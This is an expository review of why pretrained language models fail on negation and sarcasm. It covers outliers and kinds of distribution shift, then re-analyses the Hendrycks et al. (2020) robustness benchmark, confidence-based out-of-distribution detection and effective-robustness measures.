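# Negation and sarcasm in pretrained language models: rare inputs, distribution shift or something else

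## Outliers, distribution shift and the two training stages

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Such models now write essays and computer programs, but they still make mistakes with negation and sarcasm, both ordinary features of language. Negation is the use of words such as "not" and "never" to reverse a claim. In sarcasm, a speaker means roughly the opposite of what they say.

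A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may answer "Madrid". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions with and without a negation. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 52% and 40%.

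Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, report a comparable failure with sarcasm. They tested five models on everyday remarks in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and the models struggled with sarcasm and exaggeration that depend on local culture. The languages are a complication here, since a model that has read little Punjabi might miss a joke for that reason alone. English has its own cases, though. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, asked seven models to name the emotion behind indirect remarks such as "Well, that went... great.", which a programmer says after a colleague's mistake has wiped out most of the day's work. Over the whole benchmark, in which sarcasm is one of five kinds of indirect remark, the models reached only 25% accuracy, against 54% human majority agreement. Blind guessing among the eight emotions on offer would give 12.5%. (A model could notice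 the sarcasm and still name the wrong emotion, so this is not a pure test of noticing.)

One common explanation for why pretrained language models mishandle negation and sarcasm is that both are rare in the training text. Another is that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. These explanations are distinct, because a test set drawn from the training distribution can still contain rare inputs, and a shift in distribution may only change how often familiar inputs appear. Both could also be wrong, since a model might be trained on plenty of negation and still learn to ignore it.

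### Two training stages, two reference points

Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model reads text and predicts either hidden words or the next word. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reports that pretraining corpora at the time typically contained 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, usually labeled for a single task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Chat models get more general fine-tuning, on examples of good responses and often on human preferences between responses.

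There are two training datasets, so calling an input "out-of-distribution" (not drawn from the same source as the training data) is ambiguous unless one says which dataset is the reference. A sarcastic post from a social network is out-of-distribution for a classifier fine-tuned on newspaper headlines, but it is in-distribution for pretraining if the same model's pretraining text included a large crawl of social media. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on short reviews by film critics and tested them on long reviews by the public. The long reviews were out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but the models may still have seen amateur film reviews in pretraining.

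Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, define separate distributions for the pretraining, fine-tuning and test data, so a shift can occur between any two of them. Most of the 619 experiments they reviewed located the shift between the test data and the training or fine-tuning data, and far fewer looked at pretraining. They also found a growing share of "assumed" shifts, where researchers claim that training and test data differ without checking. Often nobody outside the developer can check, because the pretraining corpus is huge and private. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same reason for the shortage of work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs to large language models.

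*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on GPT-4-written short stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then tested on stories with errors added. Researchers can be certain that these errors are new to the model, but only because it is a toy. With a large model, both success and failure are hard to interpret. The model can look robust because a benchmark happens to resemble its pretraining data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and still fail under some other change.

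### Outliers and kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The distribution of a dataset, p(x, y), gives the probability of each pair, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs turn up and how often. The factor p(y|x) describes which answer is correct for a given input.

An outlier is a single input that is very improbable under the training distribution, so that p(x) is close to zero. Each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so any long sentence is improbable as an exact string. It is therefore more useful to compare a sentence with others of the same length, or to compare kinds of sentence. Outliers can occur without distribution shift. If one training sentence in ten thousand is a double negative inside a question, a test set from the same source will contain such sentences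 at about the same rate and still be in-distribution.

A distribution shift is a difference in p(x, y) between the whole training set and the whole test set. Three kinds matter for negation and sarcasm.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then classify cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same.

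In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. (They call this "label shift", but other works, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), use that name for a change in how often each answer occurs.) Concept shift often comes from context that the input leaves out. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) gives the example of slurs that some minority speakers have reclaimed, where even a human reader may be unable to judge the remark without knowing who made it. Sarcasm depends on missing context in the same way, since "Great job" can be thanks or a rebuke and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

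In subpopulation shift, the data consist of several groups and only their proportions change. Michel writes the training distribution as a weighted sum over K groups:

p(x, y) = α₁p₁(x, y) + … + α_K p_K(x, y)

The weights α add up to one. At test time, each group's distribution stays the same, but new weights β replace α.

Whether this also changes p(y|x) depends on whether the input shows which group it belongs to. A "not" is visible in the sentence, so a test set with more negated sentences has more of certain inputs, each with the same correct answer as before. This is a special case of covariate shift. Sarcasm isn't always visible, so a change in its frequency can change p(y|x). Suppose "Great job" makes up the same fraction of sincere remarks as of sarcastic ones. If sarcasm then rises from 10% to 50% of all remarks, the chance that a given "Great job" is sarcastic also rises from 10%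 to 50%. The best reading of the sentence is no longer clear, even though only the proportion of sarcastic remarks has changed.

### How a score can fall when nothing is new

The numbers in this example are invented. Call a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer. A model scores 95% on ordinary sentences and 60% on sentences with an important negation. If w is the share of important negations in a test set, then

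accuracy = (1 − w) × 95% + w × 60%

Accuracy is 94.3% when w is 2%, as in the model's training data, and 84.5% when w is 30%. The generalisation gap (the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score) is 9.8 points, even though the model is the same and the second test set contains no new kinds of sentence.

An overall score can easily hide this weakness. In the first test set the model gets 5.7% of all sentences wrong, and negations account for only 0.8 of those 5.7 points. Fixing the problem completely would raise the overall score only from 94.3% to 95.1%. In the second set negations account for 12 of 15.5 points. A researcher who sees only the two overall scores might conclude that the model cannot cope with unfamiliar text, and separate scores for negations and other sentences would correct that mistake. The larger share of negations in the second set explains the fall from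 94.3% to 84.5%, but it doesn't explain why the model scores 60% on important negations.

### Five explanations and their predictions

1. Rarity in the pretraining text. The model has met too few sentences in which a negation or a sarcastic intention affects what comes next. The count that matters is of informative examples. The word "not" may be common all the same.

2. Rarity in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining supplied the pattern, but the labelled dataset has so few cases that the model never learns to use it for the task. This cannot explain the failures of a model that had no fine-tuning for the task.

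3. Subpopulation shift at test time. The test set contains more of a group on which the model was already weak, as in the invented example.

4. Inputs of a new kind. The training data contain nothing much like the test inputs. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a plausible candidate: every word in it is common, but people rarely ask for any answer except the right one.

5. A shortcut, or a training objective that rewards ignoring the cue. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being the reason for it. "Madrid" is a likely word near "the capital of Spain" in most text, whatever else the sentence contains, and a model that learns to predict words profits from the association. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird" in models whose internal computation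 did respond to the negation.

Three tests help to separate these explanations: adding data, enlarging the model, and running a confidence-based detector. In the form that Hendrycks and colleagues used, the detector's anomaly score is the negative of the largest probability that a classifier assigns to any answer, −max_y p(y|x). A low-confidence prediction therefore gets a high score, and a score above some threshold marks the input as suspect.

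| Explanation | More data | Larger models | Confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in pretraining text | More pretraining text helps, even in the old proportions | Help | Flags the inputs |
| Rare in fine-tuning data | More labelled cases help; more pretraining text does little | Help somewhat | Flags some of the inputs |
| Subpopulation shift | Helps only if it lifts the weak group | Help only if they lift the weak group more than the rest | Flags no input as new, though more may score as hesitant |
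| Inputs of a new kind | More of the same does little; more varied data helps | Help little | Flags the inputs |
| Shortcut or objective | More of the same does nothing or harm; counterexamples help | No help, or harm | Misses the inputs |

The predictions in the data column depend heavily on which data is added. Adding negated sentences should help whether the problem is that negation is too rare or that the model has learned a shortcut, because each added sentence is a case in which ignoring "not" leads to a wrong prediction. Adding more text in the old proportions distinguishes the two explanations better. Ten times as much text contains ten times as many negations, which should relieve a shortage of examples, but the shortcut still works for the same proportion of sentences.

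Size should help with rare patterns because larger models learn more from the same text. Chang and Bergen cite evidence that the examples a larger model learns are roughly a superset of those a smaller one learns. Under the shortcut explanation, size can also hurt, since a larger model may learn the link between Spain and Madrid more firmly. Performance that falls as models grow is called inverse scaling, and rarity alone gives no reason to expect it. Under subpopulation shift, both groups can improve without the gap closing. If a larger model gains two points on each group in the invented example, the gap is still 9.8 points. The prediction for inputs of a new kind is the weakest in the column, because a larger model might generalise further from the same data.

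The detector works only to the extent that the model is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which is an assumption about the model. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated their original answer under negation more often when they had been more confident of it. This fits a shortcut better than an unfamiliar input, but the evidence is indirect because they measured confidence on the plain question, while a detector would use confidence on the negated one.

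Several of the explanations can apply to the same failure. In the invented example, errors on important negations lower the model's accuracy on its training distribution by only 0.8 points, so training puts little pressure on it to stop ignoring "not". This shortcut causes few errors in training because such negations are rare, but it causes many more on a test set with 30% negations. If a developer added negated sentences to the training data and accuracy rose, the result would support both the rarity explanation and the shortcut explanation.

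## Hendrycks et al. (2020): seven datasets under a change of source

In 2020, researchers usually tested a fine-tuned language model on held-out examples from the dataset used for fine-tuning, and pretrained models came close to human scores on many of these tests. Earlier work had found that image classifiers that score well on familiar data may do worse on data from another source. Hendrycks and colleagues built a benchmark to see whether language models had the same weakness. They fine-tuned each model on text from one source and tested it on text from another.

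The study predates ChatGPT, and even its largest models are tiny by current standards. It measured generalisation (whether a model still answers correctly on out-of-distribution text) and detection (whether a model is less confident on text it was never meant to handle).

### Datasets and models

Some of the seven datasets included information, such as a restaurant's cuisine, that let Hendrycks and colleagues split them into groups. They also paired SST-2 and IMDb, two separate collections of film reviews.

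| Dataset | Task | Sources | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | Short reviews by critics; full-length reviews by the public | Style and length |
| Yelp | Is a restaurant review positive or negative? | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | Topic and food vocabulary |
| Amazon | How many stars, from 1 to 5, did the reviewer give? | Five categories of clothing; music and films | Topic and vocabulary, slightly or drastically |
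| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Headlines and MSRpar (both news); Images and MSRvid (both captions) | Source and style within a genre |
| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | CNN; Daily Mail | Publisher |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Telephone calls; face-to-face conversations; letters | Speech or writing |

All of these shifts are relative to the fine-tuning data.

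The study compared thirteen models. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are identical inputs. Other models used word2vec or GloVe, which give each word a fixed list of numbers learned from a large body of text. These models then combined the words using a plain average, a ConvNet (which processes short runs of neighbouring words) or an LSTM (which processes one word at a time and updates a running memory). The ConvNet and LSTM learned how to combine words from the task's own training data.

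The pretrained models were Transformers, which represent each word in a way that depends on the words around it. They included BERT, in Base and Large sizes; RoBERTa, a later version of BERT Large pretrained on more data; ALBERT, another variant of BERT; and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned each model's settings for its score on the source it was trained on, and did not adapt it to the new source before testing.

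### How far the scores fell

Each cell gives a model's score on the source it was trained on, followed by its score on the new source. The STS-B scores are correlations with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Trained on, then tested on | LSTM with word2vec | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
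|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, then IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb, then SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| STS-B: Images, then MSRvid | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| STS-B: Headlines, then MSRpar | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Yelp: American, then Chinese | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
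| MNLI: Telephone, then Letters | not reported | 81.4 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 89.6 → 90.0 |

Performance fell most when models trained on Headlines were tested on MSRpar, even though both consist of news text. The LSTM lost 68.1 points, and its similarity ratings no longer had any useful relation to the human ones. RoBERTa lost 15.8 points and was still fairly accurate. The LSTM also lost much more than RoBERTa on film reviews, especially when trained on long amateur reviews and tested on short professional ones.

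Changing the cuisine barely reduced accuracy, presumably because people praise or criticize meals in similar words whatever the cuisine. The LSTM's accuracy fell by 0.8 points from American to Chinese restaurants, and RoBERTa's fell by 2.2. Pretraining therefore didn't reduce the drop here, although RoBERTa was still more accurate than the LSTM on Chinese restaurants.

The Amazon experiment used only BERT Base, fine-tuned on one product category at a time. The model's accuracy stayed about the same across men's, women's and baby clothing, but dropped when Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it on baby clothing and tested it on music. They describe this shift as closer to domain adaptation, a separate research problem in which a model is allowed to learn about the new source before the test.

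MNLI accuracy barely changed between telephone calls and letters. The published MNLI results cover only pretrained models, though, so they don't show whether pretraining was responsible or whether an LSTM's accuracy would have been equally stable.

The results support the claim that pretrained models often lose less than older ones when the source changes, though there are exceptions. Between SST-2 and IMDb, a ConvNet with GloVe lost 3.8 points, less than BERT Base (4.4) or BERT Large (5.3). BERT Base was still 6.5 points more accurate than the ConvNet on IMDb, so which is more robust depends on whether one compares losses or final scores. The claim is also limited to changes of source. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found pretrained Transformers less robust than older models to noisy data.

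### What the generalisation gap measures

The loss in each row of the earlier table is the generalisation gap, which can reflect a harder test set as well as unfamiliar text. If the new test set is harder, scores would fall even for a model trained on it. The ReCoRD results show how much difficulty can affect the gap. Here the score is the percentage of answers that match the correct one exactly, and DocQA is an older reading-comprehension model that uses GloVe.

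| Model | Trained on | Score on CNN | Score on Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | CNN | 39.0 | 29.7 |
| DocQA | Daily Mail | 36.9 | 30.8 |
| BERT Base | CNN | 53.2 | 46.7 |
| BERT Base | Daily Mail | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| RoBERTa | CNN | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| RoBERTa | Daily Mail | 73.0 | 73.0 |

DocQA scored 9.3 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN when trained on CNN, and about 6 points higher on CNN than on the Daily Mail when trained on the Daily Mail. The Daily Mail questions were harder for DocQA in both cases, so the 9.3-point drop alone doesn't show a serious failure to generalise. Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude that the score depends closely on the test set. The difference in difficulty disappears for RoBERTa.

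A better comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training source. On the Daily Mail questions, DocQA scored 30.8 after training on the Daily Mail and 29.7 after training on CNN, so training on the wrong publisher cost it only 1.1 points. On the CNN questions the cost was 2.1 points. (The correction is imperfect, since one training set may be larger or cleaner than the other.)

By the same calculation, about 20 of the 68.1 points the LSTM lost on MSRpar reflect a harder test set, or at least a worse training set, because an LSTM trained on MSRpar itself scored only 46.7 there. The other 48.6 points reflect the change of source. RoBERTa lost 11.3 points to the change of source, so pretraining still has an advantage on this pair.

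Another weakness of the gap as a measure is that a poor model has less accuracy to lose. The bag-of-words model, trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants, scored 82.2% on those and 84.6% on Italian ones. Its gap was negative, but every pretrained model scored higher on both cuisines. Later researchers have tried to address this with effective robustness, which compares a model's out-of-distribution accuracy with what its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

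### Detecting unfamiliar text from a model's confidence

A film-review classifier can only answer "positive" or "negative", and neither fits a newsgroup post about computer hardware. If the classifier's confidence dropped on such inputs, a program could set them aside for a person to check.

The method comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each possible answer. A function called the softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

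p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability. Because the exponential function grows so fast, modest differences in the raw scores produce very confident predictions. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the favoured answer a probability of 88%, and raw scores of 4 and 0 give it 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The probability is therefore a bad guide to how likely the model is to be right, but it can still rank inputs well as long as unfamiliar ones usually get lower values than familiar ones.

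Hendrycks and colleagues applied the method in four steps.

1. They trained each model to classify the SST-2 film reviews.

2. They recorded its maximum softmax probability on each SST-2 test review. With two possible answers, this is always at least 50%.

3. They recorded the same quantity on texts from five other datasets: newsgroup posts, image captions (Multi30K), English sentences from a translation dataset (WMT16), and sentence pairs from two entailment datasets (RTE and SNLI).

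4. They used the negative of each probability as the anomaly score, so a prediction made with 99% confidence scores −0.99 and one made with 60% confidence scores −0.60.

A low threshold on this score catches more of the outside texts but also flags more ordinary reviews. FAR95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, is the share of ordinary reviews that the detector flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the outside texts. If it flags 330 of 1,000 ordinary reviews at that threshold, FAR95 is 33%. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) argue for a strict recall requirement of this kind because it separates strong detectors more clearly and because users want to catch nearly all anomalies with few false alarms.

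AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen outside text has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary review. It covers all thresholds at once. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100% and a FAR95 of 0%, while guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and a FAR95 of 95%. The results below are averages over the five outside datasets.

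| Model | Mean FAR95 (lower is better) | Mean AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

The LSTM was no better than guessing at detecting outside texts. The bag-of-words model was worse than guessing on newsgroup posts. Its AUROC there was 17%, meaning it was usually more confident about a newsgroup post than about a film review. Pretrained models did much better, but even BERT Large would flag 30% of ordinary reviews when set to catch 95% of the outside texts.

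RoBERTa generalised best in most of the experiments but had a worse FAR95 than BERT Base. Its AUROC was marginally the highest in the table, so a minority of texts accounts for the worse FAR95. On image captions, RoBERTa's AUROC was 89% against BERT Large's 91%, but its FAR95 was 61% against 23%. RoBERTa must have been highly confident about more than 5% of the captions. Catching 95% of them then requires a threshold so low that the detector also flags most ordinary reviews.

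These outside texts are a strange test for deployed systems, since people seldom give a film-review classifier a pair of entailment sentences. Arora, Huang and He (2021) make this objection in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* and test more realistic shifts. When they fine-tuned a small RoBERTa on SST-2 and tested it on IMDb, its accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and the AUROC of the confidence-based detector was just 66.2%. The AUROC was low because the classifier generalised well. A classifier that is still accurate on a new source should stay confident, so its confidence gives little sign that the source has changed.

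Arora and colleagues also tried a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Using GPT-2 fine-tuned on SST-2, it reached an AUROC of 97.9% on the same pair. Perplexity comes from an estimate of p(x), the probability of the text, while a classifier's confidence comes from an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of a label given the text. A confidence-based detector therefore looks for outliers only indirectly, and it can miss a very unusual sentence if the classifier assigns one label a high probability.

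Arora and colleagues tested negation once, using MNLI sentence pairs to which other researchers had added the phrase "and false is not true", which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The confidence-based detector had an AUROC of 60.5% on these pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The shortcut explanation predicts this poor result, because a model that relies on a misleading cue is confident for the wrong reason. But perplexity did even worse, at 44.5%, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the added phrase being so short. The test is therefore weak evidence for a shortcut, and it doesn't cover sentences in which the "not" changes the correct answer.

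### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues make three claims about what affects robustness. The first is that larger models do not have smaller generalisation gaps. They base this on two sizes of BERT and four of ALBERT, all fine-tuned on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. Their other BERT results are consistent with this. When the test data changed from Headlines to MSRpar, BERT Large lost 24.7 points and BERT Base lost 17.1, which left the larger model with the lower score.

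BERT Large was still usually more accurate than BERT Base on both the old source and the new one. On ReCoRD, after training on CNN, it scored 59.8 on the Daily Mail, 13 points above BERT Base, though its gap between the two sources was slightly wider. BERT Large is only about three times the size of BERT Base, so these trends may not hold for larger models.

Hendrycks et al. claim that distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, can reduce robustness. A developer who tests the small model only on familiar data might not notice the loss. The main evidence is that DistilBERT's score fell 10.2 points between CNN and the Daily Mail, while BERT Base's fell 6.6, but the Daily Mail questions were harder to begin with. With the test set held fixed, training on the other publisher's data lowered DistilBERT's score by 1.1 points on CNN and 1.9 on the Daily Mail,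 and BERT Base's by 1.4 and 1.5, an average of about 1.5 points for each model.

The MNLI results support the claim a little better, since DistilBERT lost 1.9 points from telephone calls to letters while BERT Base gained 0.9. But on Yelp, DistilBERT trained on American restaurants gained about 2 points on each of the other cuisines, while BERT Base gained about 1 or less. Distillation may harm robustness, but these tables are weak evidence for it.

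Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues claim that larger and more diverse pretraining data helps. RoBERTa had smaller gaps than BERT Large on film reviews and sentence similarity, and they point out that more pretraining data is one of the largest differences between the two models. But RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more varied text. A bigger corpus is also more likely to contain text similar to the test set.

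Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that data fully explains why pretrained models are more robust. GloVe learned from roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT from roughly 3 billion, yet the models built on GloVe were usually less robust. They also reject the idea that pretrained models are more robust simply because they are more accurate, since gains in accuracy often fail to narrow the gap. They suggest that the training task, predicting parts of the input, may also be part of the explanation, because similar tasks had improved robustness in image classifiers.

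GloVe assigns "not" the same numbers in every sentence, so the component on top has to learn from a small labelled dataset how "not" affects the words near it. BERT can learn some of these effects in pretraining. This could explain why BERT does better with less text, but no experiment in the study isolates this effect.

Yuan and colleagues later compared fine-tuned small models with five large ones in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP*. Given enough labelled data, the small models did significantly better in-distribution. Out-of-distribution, large models did better when given a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. This doesn't overturn the 2020 finding about size, because the two groups of models differed in both size and their use of labelled data.

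### Where negation and sarcasm are in these datasets

The benchmark's reviews and sentence pairs contain plenty of negation and probably some sarcasm, but none of the splits isolates either from the other changes that come with a new source. IMDb reviews differ from SST-2 reviews in length, style and authorship, and perhaps in how often they contain "not". The LSTM loses 26.3 points between IMDb and SST-2, but we cannot tell how many of the new errors involve a negation.

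A small gap is no more informative. If important negations made up 2% of both sources, the invented model described earlier would have a gap of zero and look robust, even though it got 40% of those negations wrong. RoBERTa also does worse on important negations in SST-2, though less severely. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) reports an F1 score (an accuracy-like score from 0 to 1) of 0.86 on important negations and 0.95 on unimportant ones.

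Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a benchmark like theirs can expose shortcuts, because out-of-distribution examples are unlikely to contain the same accidental patterns as the training data. This works if the pattern is specific to one source. But ignoring "not" may work in both critics' and amateurs' reviews, in which case training on one and testing on the other will not expose the shortcut.

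Sarcasm is even harder to find in these results. A review that sarcastically calls a film "a triumph" has the same "negative" label as a plainly hostile one, so the overall score doesn't separate a model's errors on sarcastic reviews from its other errors. To measure the errors on sarcasm, someone would first have to read the reviews and mark the sarcastic ones. Negation is easier to isolate because a researcher can add or remove a "not" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

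## Later tests that adjust robustness for accuracy

Comparing models by their generalisation gap ignores their original accuracy. A model that does well on a task usually does well on new text too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing the test photographs lowers one image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second loses far more but is still slightly more accurate after the change. Judging either one requires knowing how well an ordinary classifier with the same original accuracy does on the new photographs.

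### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues answer this by scoring many ordinary models, the baseline, on both test sets and fitting a curve β through the results. The curve gives the accuracy to expect on the new test set from any accuracy on the old one. A model's effective robustness is its score on the new set minus this expected score:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

If ordinary classifiers that score 90% on the original test set score 78% on the new photographs, the one that scored 76% has an effective robustness of −2 points. A harder test set also lowers the ordinary classifiers' scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out if it affects all models alike.

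The curve becomes a straight line when each accuracy p is converted to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches the scale near 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% is almost 18 times as long as a step from 50% to 51%.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on difficult video frames. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much an intervention meant to make a model more robust changes its accuracy on the new test set.

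Of the remedies tested on 204 image classifiers, only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did not always help. A network trained on a billion Instagram photographs scored 1.5 points above the accuracy expected from its standard test score, while one trained on 300 million photographs collected by Google scored 0.23 points below it.

In the invented example with important negations, a model that learned to handle all of them would gain 0.8 points on the ordinary test set and 12 on the set with 30% negations. If ordinary models gain about one point on the second set for each point on the first, this model's effective robustness is about 11 points. But a model that ignores "not" as often as the baseline models do has an effective robustness of about zero, so the measure can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

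### How regular is the trend?

Effective robustness is only useful if accuracy on one test set predicts accuracy on the other. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models to find out when it does. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale much like the logit, the models usually fell on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a later reproduction of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in the new scores. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern neural networks.

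Models trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the data, also stayed on the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes this as an important property of effective robustness: it stays the same when the amount of training data changes but the distribution does not. The rarity explanation predicts that more text in the old proportions will help with negation. Such text could improve both scores and leave effective robustness at zero, so testing that prediction requires comparing the scores themselves.

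The trend has exceptions. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. When Miller and colleagues added simple random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

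The effect of pretraining also varied by dataset. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both test sets but stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, pretrained models followed a different line. The researchers conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helped the models handle camera angles missing from the wildlife training set.

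### A worked example from the 2020 benchmark

The benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues tested ten models on film reviews after fine-tuning on SST-2. Seven of them are not pretrained Transformers and can serve as a baseline. An ordinary least-squares line through those seven gives

expected IMDb accuracy = 3.9 + 0.885 × SST-2 accuracy

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | Expected on IMDb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
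| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 | −1.3 |
| Average, word2vec | 81.4 | 76.4 | 75.9 | +0.5 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 | −3.3 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 79.4 | +1.6 |
| Average, GloVe | 80.3 | 74.5 | 74.9 | −0.4 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 81.2 | +0.9 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 78.9 | +2.1 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 85.2 | +2.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 86.7 | +1.6 |
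| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 88.5 | +4.3 |

RoBERTa is 4.3 points above the line and BERT Base is 2.3 points above it, so both are more accurate on IMDb than expected from their SST-2 scores. The adjustment also reverses the order of BERT Base and the GloVe ConvNet. The ConvNet had a slightly smaller raw gap, but BERT Base has marginally higher effective robustness.

This is weak evidence, because it extrapolates from a line fitted to only seven data points. The best baseline model scored 87.5% on SST-2, and RoBERTa scored 8.1 points higher. The usual 95% prediction interval is about ±10 points for RoBERTa and ±8 for BERT Base, wide enough to be consistent with no advantage. Fitting the line on the logit scale reduces the estimated advantage to 2.5 points for RoBERTa, 1.8 for BERT Base and 0.6 for BERT Large.

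The opposite direction, from IMDb to SST-2, gives better evidence. A line through the same seven models explains only 6% of the variation, so there is hardly any trend to fit, but the IMDb scores are close enough to compare models directly. BERT Base scored 91.8% on IMDb and 87.6% on SST-2. The GloVe LSTM scored 91.3% and 79.9%, and the word2vec ConvNet, the best of the seven older models on SST-2, scored 91.0% and 83.0%. BERT Base led these two models by less than a point on IMDb but by at least 4.6 points on SST-2. Its greater accuracy on IMDb can't plausibly explain the larger lead.

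### Wrong labels in the fine-tuning data

Mishra and colleagues tested the same ten kinds of model on the same two review datasets and concluded that pretrained Transformers are less robust to noise, meaning wrong labels in the fine-tuning data. They flipped a share of the training labels between positive and negative and left the evaluation data unchanged. Because the reviews don't change, this is a shift in p(y|x) between fine-tuning and test data, unlike a change from critics' reviews to amateurs'.

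| Model | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, word2vec | 80.8 | 80.5 | 0.2 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 86.3 | 82.9 | 3.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 85.9 | 81.7 | 4.2 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 | 88.0 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa | 94.9 | 88.7 | 6.2 |
| BERT Base | 91.4 | 80.4 | 11.0 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 90.8 | 72.9 | 17.9 |
| Bag of words | 85.6 | 64.7 | 20.9 |

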